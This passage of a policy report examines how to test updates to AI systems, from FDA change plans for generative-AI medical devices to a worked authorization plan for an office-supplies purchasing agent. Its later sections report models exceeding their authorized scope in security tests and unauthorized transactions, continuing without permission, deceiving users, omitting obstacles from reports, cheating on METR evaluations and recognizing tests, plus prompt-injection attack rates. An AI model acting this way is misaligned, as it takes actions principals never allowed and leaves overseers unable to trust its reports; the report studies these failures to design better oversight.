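- staying within its purpose when a user tries to talk it into something else;
- admitting uncertainty;
- calculating a dose from a patient's weight;
- giving consistent advice when the patient rewords the question.

Checking for consistency requires running the same test repeatedly. If the symptom checker sends a patient with signs of a stroke to the hospital in 95 of every 100 runs, a single run will usually pass.

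The maker would set its methods and acceptance criteria in advance and test the finished device, not only the foundation model. Higher medical exam scores for a supplier's new model therefore wouldn't show that the symptom checker had improved.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, would test the device in real or realistic use. The least demanding method runs it on past patients' data. In shadow deployment, the device processes current cases but clinicians don't see its answers. The maker could also use actors as patients, have clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, or run a prospective study, which follows patients from the start. The FDA doesn't expect to require a prospective study for every device.

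The Chamber would prefer tests of specific tasks to claims of "competency," which it thinks imply human-like general ability. This objection is particularly strong for updates, because a new model might get better at diagnosis but worse at calculating doses, which rarely happens with a doctor. A single overall score could hide that dangerous loss. The disagreement may be partly about the word "competency," however, since the FDA's ten elements already separate many of these skills.

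Lenz also points out that the FDA would have makers set acceptance criteria in advance but doesn't discuss how to construct the design requirements behind those criteria. When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA mentions comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice." The two comparisons could give very different results, since a device might do better than the median clinician and still fall well short of the panel.

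### Testing the changed device again

The first assessment could also serve as a baseline. After a change to the model, prompt or any other part, the maker would benchmark the device again on the same capabilities and compare the results.

Repeated benchmarking has an advantage over an ordinary PCCP, because the maker can write the test without knowing what the change will be. But it lacks the protection of a limited list of changes. On its own, it would admit any change that passed, even one that gave the symptom checker an ability the benchmark didn't cover, such as interpreting photographs of rashes.

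Rerunning the benchmarks also repeats only the first stage of the assessment. The FDA warns that benchmarking may not show how a device will perform in clinical use. A maker that skipped the second stage would be releasing the new version on weaker evidence than the original. Shadow deployment could fill some of this gap at moderate cost. The maker could run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks and have clinicians examine the cases where the two versions gave different advice.

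A foundation model's supplier may also train its next version on data that include the questions from a public benchmark, so the score could rise without any improvement in care. Innolitics reports that the FDA identifies this problem, called data contamination. The device maker can reduce the risk by writing its own test cases and keeping them from the supplier, but this is hard if every test sends the questions to the supplier's computers.

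The FDA hasn't decided which changes would need its permission. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorization before release, with PCCPs as one way to handle changes the maker can anticipate.

### Finding out what the supplier has done

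A maker can't test an update it doesn't know about. The FDA asks how makers should detect changes by suppliers and, as Covington reports, mentions both contracts and technical controls. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate advance notice and version pinning, which lets them keep using a particular version of the model.

Innolitics also suggested to the FDA in 2024 that a maker could repeat a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. This would probably reveal a large change quickly, but it could miss one that affects few patients. If an update worsens advice about a condition that affects one patient in 500, there is about a 67% chance that a random set of 200 test cases doesn't include that condition, and repeating the same cases every night wouldn't help. The maker would need to deliberately add cases for rare but dangerous conditions.

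A contract may not solve the problem either, because the supplier may eventually withdraw the old model. When an update fails its test under an ordinary PCCP, the maker keeps selling the existing version. The maker of the symptom checker can't do that if the existing version stops working on a date the supplier has chosen. It would have to find another model, which also needs testing, or take the product off the market. This gives the maker a strong incentive to accept a poor test result.

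The FDA's other idea is a voluntary master file, in which a foundation-model supplier would give the FDA confidential information about its model. Device makers could refer to the file in their submissions with the supplier's permission. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to a practice for drugs, in which a gel capsule maker can tell the FDA what is in its capsules without revealing the recipe to the drug company that uses them.

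According to Hall Render, the file could describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures and its results for different patient groups. It could also include the supplier's commitments about updates. The file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

A master file would help the FDA more than the device maker. Under a PCCP, the maker decides whether a new version meets the plan, but it might never see the confidential information that would help it judge. The file would also need updating whenever the model changed. Suppliers may not want to take part, and the FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose." Innolitics suggests that device makers might give suppliers an incentive by choosing models whose suppliers make FDA review easier.

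### Less evidence before release and more afterward

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. The monitoring could include regular benchmarking and having independent clinicians review a sample of the device's answers.

Innolitics strongly favors trading less testing before release for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release tests only one version at one time, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest because it sells engineering and regulatory services to companies that make these devices. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, also welcomed the focus on monitoring. She told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Her argument supports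 more monitoring but not necessarily less testing before release.

Lenz doubts that the FDA would do this. The agency has said before that data collected after sale could settle some remaining questions about a device, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to rely on such data.

Monitoring also finds problems only after they have reached patients. Suppose the symptom checker handles 10,000 conversations a week and an update causes a serious error in one of every 1,000. If clinicians review 200 random conversations a week, they will see such an error about once every five weeks. By then, about 50 patients will have received bad advice. Relying on monitoring makes more sense for poison ivy than for chest pain, and even for poison ivy the maker needs an earlier version it can restore.

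### When another AI grades the answers

Clinicians can't read thousands of answers after every update, so device makers may use another AI model as a judge. The FDA expects people who grade a device's answers to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. According to Innolitics, the FDA adds that this expectation "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (large language model). Innolitics reads this as conditional acceptance of AI judges, but the FDA's statement appears in a discussion paper, which can't approve a method.

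Innolitics proposes that a maker have people grade 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, then use those to train an AI judge to grade the rest. Engineers and radiologists would audit the judge, which would need an acceptance rate above 95%, and a second AI model would check its grades.

A judge could agree with clinicians that often and still choose the wrong version. In this invented example, the new version makes more errors than the old one, but the judge misses half of them:

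| Out of 1,000 answers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong answers the judge catches | 36 | 30 |
| Good answers the judge marks wrong | 10 | 9 |
| Total the judge marks wrong | 46 | 39 |
| Judge's agreement with clinicians | 98.6% | 96.1% |

The judge would rate the new version above the old one, even though the new version makes 50% more errors. This could happen if the new model words its mistakes more convincingly, or if it and the judge learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

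If a judge helped select an update, the maker would therefore need clinicians to grade some of the new version's answers, including ones the judge had passed. In this example, about three of every 100 passed answers from the new version are wrong, compared with fewer than one in 200 from the old version. Auditing the judge only on the old version's answers would not have revealed this increase. The sample would also need enough high-risk cases, because missing a few emergencies is worse than wording many answers badly.

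The risk grows if the maker uses the judge to choose among many candidates. If the maker tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, that prompt may be the best, or it may be the one whose errors the judge is worst at detecting. Clinicians who did not help choose the prompt should compare the new version with the original on new cases. The maker should also score both versions with the same version of the judge, since a supplier's update to the judge could otherwise look like an improvement in the device.

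The FDA asks whether AI supervisors could monitor devices after sale. It recognizes that manufacturers would have to evaluate the supervisors too.

### Agents and systems that rewrite themselves

The FDA asks separate questions about agentic systems, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks and may use other software to do so. Many of these systems, such as an agent that only handles paperwork, may not be medical devices, but one that controls another device or takes clinically significant action could be. The FDA asks how autonomy, tool use and human oversight should affect the acceptance criteria, though Covington notes that the agency proposes no separate framework for agentic systems.

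Small losses in accuracy matter more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without error about 82% of the time. If an update lowers the accuracy of each step to 98%, that falls to about 67%. In this example, a non-inferiority margin of one percentage point per step permits a loss of about 15 points on the whole task. The maker should therefore set a margin for the complete task as well.

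Innolitics's list of what to benchmark in agents includes whether they recognize when a tool has failed and whether they stop for human approval before an irreversible action. Testing whether the agent stops for approval would also be useful for the restaurant owner's delegate, since signing a contract is often hard to undo.

Some agents could also change themselves by rewriting their own prompts, saving lessons from past cases or adding new tools. A PCCP is probably a poor fit for these self-evolving agents, because the FDA wants a short, specific list of changes and the agents can make many that nobody has described.

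A maker could instead list a method of change, such as letting the agent revise its prompt whenever the revision passes a benchmark. This would be much broader than the class of phones in the skin-lesion plan, because "any instruction that the agent finds useful" sets no checkable limits.

A narrower plan might work. The maker could let the agent choose among ten prompts the maker had already tested, or update a hospital's list of telephone numbers. The agent could propose any other changes, and the maker could test them and release them together once a month. The agent would improve more slowly, but each release would be a fixed version that the maker could compare with the original and withdraw if it performed badly.

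## Writing an advance authorization for an AI delegate's updates

No regulator requires a change plan for an AI delegate that buys vegetables or printer paper, so a principal who wants one has to agree on it with the delegate's provider. There seems to be no published proposal for a PCCP that a private buyer could use, but researchers have proposed most of the parts separately. The office-supplies plan below is new and fits those parts into the FDA's structure.

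### Existing proposals for AI agents

The closest proposal is Zhang and Zhang's *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026). In their model, a user who grants authority to an agent sets a ceiling on what it may do and lists the kinds of change that leave the grant in force. If the agent changes in any other way, a monitor that the agent can't alter suspends the grant before its next significant action, even if that action is below the ceiling. An agent that performs well can gain more freedom below the ceiling, but only the user can raise the ceiling.

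The ceiling resembles a device's intended use, and the list resembles a Description of Modifications, although Zhang and Zhang cite nothing from the FDA. The main thing missing is a Modification Protocol. They advise measuring an agent again after switching its model, but they don't say what to measure or what result would be good enough. They also haven't measured how often their rule would interrupt useful work.

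Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a rule that fills much of that gap. Developers freeze the new version and test it on fresh cases. It must beat the current version by a meaningful amount on at least one goal, and it may not fall below a fixed reference version by more than a set margin on any protected ability. It must also pass every mandatory check, such as limits on the tools it can use, regardless of how well it scores elsewhere. A version that passes starts with a limited release. Lonkar checked the statistics in a simulation but hasn't tried the rule on a real agent.

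In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) proposes a plan for lenders that is much like a PCCP and relies on the EU AI Act's exemption for changes planned in advance. A lender would document every kind of edit that its credit agents may make to their own instructions and tools, and the test that each edit must pass. But the underlying model has to stay fixed, so the plan excludes model changes, which matter most to someone whose delegate runs on a rented model.

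Payment standards don't seem to solve the problem either. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines signed mandates for a purchase and its payment, which can serve as evidence in a dispute. According to Eco, a payments vendor, the protocol ties a mandate to the user's signature or to a key the user has authorized an agent to use, but it doesn't itself attest to the agent's identity. If so, a mandate might keep working after the provider replaces the model that uses the key. A later version could address this, since further work on the standard is planned at FIDO, an industry association for authentication.

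### Translating the parts

Suppose an architecture firm has an AI delegate buy its office supplies. The delegate may spend up to $5,000 an order and may buy only from sellers the firm has approved. The company that provides the delegate rents the model inside it from a separate supplier. The firm is the principal, and its office manager makes decisions about the delegate.

The mandate takes the place of the intended use, and no update can change it. The firm can still change the mandate, but it must then change the tests too. In Akhtyamov's simulation, after the rules for flagging customers changed, a test that still used the old correct answers rejected all 8,490 proposed edits, including 470 proposals of the correct edit. Similarly, if the firm lowered its limit to $4,000 but its tests still counted a $4,500 order as correct, a version that obeyed the new limit would score worse than one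 that ignored it.

The Description of Modifications becomes a list of permitted changes. For the list to work, the firm and the provider need to agree on what counts as a new version. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends saving regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, because without them a provider can't distinguish a real change from ordinary variation.

Memory is the hardest of these to handle, since a delegate may save something after every order. A note that a seller delivers on Tuesdays is harmless, but a note that the seller gives discounts for payment in advance could change what the delegate agrees to. The firm could let the delegate remember facts about products and prices but treat any saved instruction about how to buy as a change to the delegate.

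The Modification Protocol becomes a set of tests that the provider and the principal choose together. The provider knows more about testing, but the office manager knows which mistakes would hurt the firm. She may remember, for example, the $3,000 of chairs that didn't fit and couldn't be returned.

Her help matters most for mistakes that nobody notices at the time. In Akhtyamov's simulation, analysts reviewed every customer that the agent flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so they saw its false alarms and few of its misses. When the agent could adopt any edit that reduced the visible errors, it adopted 550, of which 309 made it worse. In 49 of 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged. With a proper test on past cases, it adopted 144 edits and none did harm. (Akhtyamov admits that this zero is weak evidence, because the cases used to check for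 harm were very similar to those in the test.)

Similarly, an office sees the price of every order but may not notice that the delegate gave up the right to return the goods until someone needs to return them. If the provider tunes the delegate to save money, every update could make this problem worse.

An Impact Assessment would list what could go wrong with each permitted change and match each risk to a test. For example, a successor model might get lower prices by accepting worse terms, so some test sellers should offer a discount in exchange for giving up the right to return the item.

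A deviation would suspend the new version's authority until the principal decides what to do. The FDA can act against a maker after it breaks its plan, but the firm needs the suspension to take effect before the next order. The software that enforces the suspension has to be outside the delegate, for example in the system that sends orders to sellers.

Suspension must also cover orders already in progress. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, cites a warning from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, that a purchasing agent could get approval for a purchase, then use that approval to complete it after the user has lowered the spending limit. Shajari proposes numbering each state of the agent's authority and rejecting any action approved under an earlier number. In the firm's case, an order the suspended version prepared on Friday couldn't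 go out on Monday without a new check.

### Three groups of changes

Some changes can take effect immediately, without new consent or a full set of tests. One example is a security fix that stops the delegate from following hidden instructions on a seller's web page to ignore its spending limit. Another is a correction to a prompt that led the delegate to read "box of 10 pens" as ten boxes. Both changes bring the delegate closer to what the firm has already authorized, and waiting two weeks would leave a known fault in place.

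A provider could call almost any change to the prompt a correction. Adding just the five words "Be flexible about delivery terms" could affect every negotiation. Zhang and Zhang put changes to an agent's instructions in the same class as a change of model, because both can alter how the agent chooses its actions. The firm should therefore accept a correction in advance only if the provider can name the mistake and show which part of the mandate it violated. A short set of tests on the same day would help catch side effects.

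A successor model belongs in the next group of updates, which needs the full tests before taking effect. It does the same job as the old model, but its behavior could differ anywhere, and nobody can predict how from the supplier's description. The firm already knows what a good purchase looks like, so it can at least measure the result. Changes to the model's settings or to how the delegate reads catalogs also belong in this group. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats model updates and changes to tools' interfaces as reasons to evaluate an agent again.

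The last group, which includes new tools, higher spending limits and new kinds of commitment, needs fresh consent however good the test results are. If a delegate places 300 orders of $4,000 without a mistake, the firm has learned that the delegate is good at placing $4,000 orders, but no test of the delegate can show whether the firm could afford a mistake on a $40,000 order. The firm should also have to consent to any change in the tests, the records or the software that enforces the limits, because these make the rest of the plan safe.

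An update can shift authority from the principal to the delegate without fitting any of these descriptions, as the restaurant owner found when her delegate stopped asking about self-renewing orders. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that a government agency should normally have to follow a fuller procedure before adopting an AI update that moves an outcome, such as the share of disability claims approved, past a threshold set in advance. The firm could set a similar threshold for how often its delegate asks for approval, so that a large drop would require consent even if no single decision broke a rule.

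### The office-supplies plan

The firm and the provider might agree on this:

1. The delegate may buy office supplies for the firm in one-time orders of up to $5,000, including tax and delivery, from sellers on the approved list. It may not split a larger purchase into several orders. It must ask the office manager before buying anything that can't be returned. No update changes these terms.
2. Any change to the model, its settings, its instructions or its tools creates a new version, and so does any saved instruction about how to buy. Version 1, which the firm tested before granting authority, is the original version.
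3. The provider may release security fixes and corrections of named mistakes at once. It must run the 120 limit tests on the same day and inform the office manager within one working day.
4. The provider may release a successor model after 500 test negotiations, including the 120 limit tests, if no order breaks the terms in clause 1, total spending is no more than 2% above the original version's after allowing for chance, and the delegate asks for approval at least 50 times. The original version asked 60 times. The same tests apply to changes in settings or catalog reading.
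5. All other changes need the firm's consent, including new tools, higher limits, new kinds of commitment, and changes to the plan, the tests, the records or the software that enforces the limits.
6. The office manager gets 14 days' notice of a successor model, with its test results. For its first 14 days, the new version handles only orders under $500.
7. The provider keeps the last accepted version ready to use as a fallback and applies security fixes to it. It gives 60 days' notice if it can no longer do so.
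8. If the provider releases a version without following the plan, that version loses its authority, and the fallback takes over until the firm decides.

In the 120 limit tests, sellers try to get the delegate to break a limit, perhaps by adding a delivery charge at the last moment. The other 380 tests are ordinary purchases. The plan allows no breaches, although 500 tests without a breach can't show that a version will never break a limit.

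The price test uses total spending because an average percentage could hide an increase in the total. Suppose a new version pays 5% less on 400 orders of $100 and 10% more on 100 orders of $4,000. The average price change per order is a 2% decrease, but the firm's total bill rises by $38,000, or almost 9%. When a negotiation ends without a deal, the provider should count the order at the seller's list price. Otherwise, a version could lower its total by walking away from difficult sellers.

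The authorization also limits notice. Ferrario and Hatherley warn that telling users about every change would overload them, and propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose. The office manager gets one line about a security fix but a full set of results for a new model, the notice she most needs to read.

### Three updates under the plan

The provider now offers three updates, each with a successor model. It runs each new version and the original against the same test sellers. The figures are invented.

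| Result | Original version | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders that broke a limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average cost per purchase | $1,200 | $1,209 | $1,162 | $1,185 |
| Requests for approval | 60 | 61 | 58 | 57 |
| New tools | – | None | None | Electronic signature |
| Outcome | – | Released | Rejected | Needs consent |

The 2% margin allows an extra $24 per purchase. Suppose the difference in cost between two versions varies from one negotiation to another with a standard deviation of $150. The upper confidence bound for the average difference is then

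average difference + 1.645 × 150/√500

which adds about $11 to the measured difference. Version 2 cost $9 more than the original, so its upper bound is about $20 and it passes. Lonkar's rule would also require it to be better at something, but the firm's plan doesn't, because a supplier's decision to retire a model may force a change that brings no improvement.

Version 3 saves $38 per purchase and easily passes the price test. But in one negotiation, it agreed on a price of $4,850 and then accepted a $240 delivery charge, for a total of $5,090. That breaks the limit, so the provider can't release version 3, and version 2 stays in use.

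The provider might reply that one small breach in 500 is a poor reason to give up a 3% saving. The firm may agree and can then raise its limit or change the plan, but that is the firm's choice. The provider could also instruct the delegate to add up all charges before accepting an offer. The repaired version would need new tests, since the provider has seen the case that failed.

Version 4 passes every test. The provider has also given it an electronic-signature tool, because other customers want their delegates to sign annual supply contracts. None of the firm's test sellers offered such a contract, so the tests did not measure how well version 4 would use its new ability, as with the monitor that learned to predict instability. If version 4 signed a contract for $4,800 of supplies a month, each monthly order would be under the order limit, but the firm would be committed to spending $57,600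 over the year.

The office manager could refuse version 4, or she could ask for it without the signature tool. Removing the tool would create another new version under clause 2, so the provider should run the tests again. She could also agree to annual contracts with conditions, such as a limit of $20,000 a year and her approval of each one. The provider would then need new tests in which sellers offer contracts with automatic renewal and cancellation fees.

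Clause 5 catches version 4 because the provider announced a new tool. It might not catch a version that found an annual plan on a seller's website and accepted it by ticking a box at checkout. The order system would process this as a $4,800 purchase and let it through. Zhang and Zhang's guarantee holds only if the information the monitor gets from a request includes everything the action will do. The firm could ask its approved sellers to limit its account to one-time orders, so that a subscription would fail even if the delegate tried to buy one.

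### Keeping the fallback available

The plan's fallback after a deviation and its option to keep the old version in service after a failed test depend on the same model. As with the symptom checker, the supplier can remove both options by withdrawing that model, or change the delegate's behavior by updating it. Akhtyamov recommends keeping the model version and settings fixed, repeating tests regularly, and recording what the tools return.

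Large suppliers commonly let developers request a dated version of a model and give notice before retiring it. They may also offer a general name that always points to the newest version. The provider should avoid using that name for the firm's delegate. Availability and notice periods can vary by supplier, model and contract, so the plan should state the exact model version, its earliest retirement date and the notice the supplier has promised.

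The firm can work out how much notice it needs. Suppose the provider takes ten days to prepare a new version and five to test it. The plan then requires 14 days' notice and another 14 days in which the old version still handles the larger orders. The whole process takes 43 days if the first attempt passes, and each failure adds 15. With 60 days' notice, the provider has time for one failed attempt. With 30, it can't follow the plan or deliver what the firm is promised in clause 7.

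Retirement also affects the price test. Once version 1's model is gone, the provider can't run it on new negotiations, and could compare later versions with its saved results only on the old tests. Lonkar's approach is to test a replacement for the reference version while the old one still works, and then track the total loss the two comparisons could allow.

If version 2 became the reference with a new 2% margin, a later version could cost about 4% more than the original. To keep the total at 2%, the firm would have to subtract the $20 that version 2 might already have lost, leaving a margin of $4. A later version would need to measure at least $7 cheaper than version 2 to pass a test of the same size. The firm could instead run a larger test of version 2 while the original is still available, which would reduce the uncertainty and leave more of the margin for later versions.

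The provider could also protect the fallback by keeping a second model from another supplier that has already passed the tests. Or it could use an open-weight model, which it can download and run on its own computers, so no supplier could switch it off. The firm might pay higher prices if the model negotiates less well, and the provider would have to do its own maintenance.

If no accepted version remains, the delegate should stop placing orders. It could still find products and prepare orders for the office manager to approve. She would lose some time, but the firm wouldn't have to let an untested version spend its money just because a supplier had retired the old one.

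## Whether tests can show that a new version will stay within its mandate

Before the architecture firm accepts a new version of the model, it needs to know whether that version buys as well as the old one and whether it stays within the firm's limits. The office-supplies plan uses the same 500 test negotiations to check both, but they test buying performance much better than compliance with the limits.

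Every negotiation produces a price, so each test improves the estimate of average cost, and a few hundred are enough for a useful non-inferiority test. But breaches of the mandate are rare, so most tests will end without one whether the new version is very safe or only fairly safe, and the firm learns little from each such test.

### What 500 clean tests prove

Suppose the new version would break a limit in a fraction p of the firm's transactions. If the tests are independent and representative of those transactions, the chance of seeing no breach in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the breach rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

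(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 500 clean tests, the upper bound is 0.6%, or an average of 60 breaches in 10,000 transactions. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the tests can't rule out 0.6%. To bring the bound down to one breach in 10,000, the provider would need about 30,000 clean tests.

The result is weaker for the cases that worry the firm most. Only 120 of its 500 tests involve sellers who try to get the delegate to break a limit, so the bound for such sellers is 3/120, or 2.5%. If those tests cover 12 different tricks with ten tests each, the bound for any one trick is about 26%. (The 3/n shortcut is slightly too high for so few tests.)

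Repeating a test doesn't always add much either. Suppose the provider writes 50 scenarios and runs each one ten times. If the delegate does the same thing in all ten runs of a scenario, the 500 runs count as only 50 tests, and the bound is about 6%.

An update also leaves the firm with weaker evidence about its delegate, even if the new version is safer. If the old version has placed 3,000 real orders without a breach, the upper bound on its breach rate is 0.1%, while the new version's starts at 0.6%. The old record is still some evidence about the new version if the two behave alike, but the firm can't assume that they do in the rare cases where a breach is most likely.

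### Unfamiliar orders and sellers who adapt

These bounds apply only to transactions like the ones in the tests. Suppose the firm opens an office abroad, and 5% of its orders now go to sellers who quote prices without tax. If the provider never tested such orders, the delegate might get all of them wrong. The upper bound for all the firm's orders would then rise from 0.6% to about 5.6%.

A more serious problem is that sellers can learn to exploit weaknesses that the tests miss. If the new version ignores any charge that a seller calls a refundable deposit, and this wording comes up in one negotiation in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that 500 random tests will never include it. The weakness would cost the firm little as long as sellers used the phrase only by accident. But a seller who noticed the weakness could use the phrase in every order, and the breach rate with that seller would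 rise from 0.1% to nearly 100% without any change to the delegate.

A seller could also find the weakness sooner than the firm's own order volume suggests. If the same delegate buys for hundreds of firms, a large seller can try different wordings across all their orders and keep the ones that work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on one of its main models, includes tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The firm used 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, with goals such as unauthorized financial transactions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

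That is a large improvement, but the number of attempts still matters. In OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 500 would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Most sellers want repeat business and won't try this repeatedly, so these figures are a better guide to what a determined cheat could do than to ordinary trading.

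The provider can make its tests more realistic by using test sellers that adapt their tactics to the delegate's replies. It should count how many sellers eventually succeed, not how many messages do. It should also search for new weaknesses in each version, since testing only the tricks that fooled the old version may miss others that fool the new one.

### Greater ability, but not always greater restraint

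Recent evidence doesn't support assuming that more capable models also keep to their limits more reliably. If they did, the firm could treat good results on the task as some reassurance about the limits.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It ran the model through simulations of difficult security exercises and recorded whether the model attacked software outside the exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity, and the tests involved no real systems.

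Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run of a later AISI test of attacks on a well-defended simulated network, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. In these two tests, the newer model was more capable but worse at staying within bounds.

But OpenAI found the opposite in its own test. It gave both models extremely hard security problems and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the models weren't supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This test also ran without the usual safeguards.

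The two tests compared the same two models in the same field but ranked them in opposite orders. A buyer who had seen only one test would have been confident in a ranking that might be wrong. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its new model is better, although it built its test after an earlier security incident and says it didn't create training exercises to match the test. AISI is independent of OpenAI, and observing a failure is usually stronger evidence than not observing one. But AISI's result would matter less if GPT-6 Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nothing in the test was real.

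The wording of the limits also made a large difference. OpenAI's system card, published before AISI's account, gives a lower figure for GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulations, 60 of 499 runs (12%). It isn't clear why this differs from 29.2%. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. The clearer instructions helped a great deal, but the 95% upper bound on the rate is still about 1.3%, so the result doesn't establish that the model will stay within its limits.

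GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting, which is what a principal would want. AISI's system replied automatically, telling the model to use its best judgment, and the model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The firm should therefore test what its delegate does when it asks the office manager for permission and gets her automatic vacation reply.

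Out-of-scope actions also happen outside simulations. AISI had a security incident in 2026 when agents it was testing with live internet access went beyond the permitted targets in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 out-of-scope actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

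### Evidence closer to purchasing

OpenAI's tests of office work are more relevant than hacking exercises with safeguards off, which can't predict how often a delegate will overspend. The model worked with email, browsers and sales software under deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but it always had a safe way to finish the task. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a written policy on when the model should get the user's approval, for example before a purchase.

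| Unauthorized transactions | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the approval policy | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| With the approval policy | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |

GPT-6 Astra did best here, so greater ability doesn't have to mean less restraint. But ability and restraint don't reliably go together. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6 Terra on OpenAI's test of clinical work but made more unauthorized transactions. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the written policy reduced its rate of unauthorized transactions almost as much as replacing it with GPT-6 Astra, so a firm may not need a new model to get better behavior.

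These results raise a problem for the firm's plan, which allows no breaches. If its 120 limit tests were as hard as OpenAI's, a version with a 4.3% breach rate would pass all of them only about 0.5% of the time. The provider would be tempted to write easier tests, and passing them would be weaker evidence. It would be better to keep the hard tests, publish the number of failures, and apply the zero-breach rule only to clear cases, such as an order obviously over $5,000.

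In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* that the model improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorization and on telling users what work it had done. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and was more deceptive than its predecessor.

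Those two changes may be related. Training a lazy model to finish its tasks could also make it more likely to work around a refusal. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that it's hard to get this balance right, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A purchasing delegate could have the same problem. If the approved seller is out of chairs, a lazy version might give up too soon, while a persistent one might order chairs that can't be returned.

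This case also supports testing, since OpenAI's tests found the problem before the public got the model. But OpenAI could examine the model's internals and delay its release, while a provider that rents the model may be unable to do either.

A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did reach the public. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The firm should therefore score a new version from the order records rather than the delegate's own account of its actions.

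### When breaking the rules improves the score

If a test scores results without checking how the model got them, rule-breaking can look like ability. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

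GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same setup, by exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden methods. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

- about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule;
- about 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

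METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

The firm's price test has the same weakness. A new version that got discounts by inventing lower offers from rivals would look like a better negotiator than an honest version, so the provider would have a reason to release it. To prevent this, the provider should count any deal won through a false statement at the seller's list price, as it does when a negotiation ends without a deal. This requires detecting the false statements by checking what the delegate told the seller against what the delegate knew.

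The problem affects more than one company's models. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. The Decoder notes that the methods varied from model to model, so a detector built for one model's cheating may miss another's. If the firm's provider changes suppliers, it may need to check for new kinds of cheating as well as the old ones.

### Models that recognize a test

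A delegate could also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Apollo Research, which checks models for deception, found that at one high effort setting, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 50.6%. Apollo saw little misbehavior but didn't regard that as substantial evidence about the model either way, because of this awareness and the short testing period.

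This could raise the 3/n bound substantially. Suppose a delegate recognizes half of the firm's 500 tests and always obeys the limits in those. Only the other 250 show how it would handle a real order, so the bound doubles to 1.2%. If it recognizes 90%, only 50 tests are informative and the bound rises to about 6%. The firm can't easily make this correction, because the delegate may recognize a test without writing anything about it.

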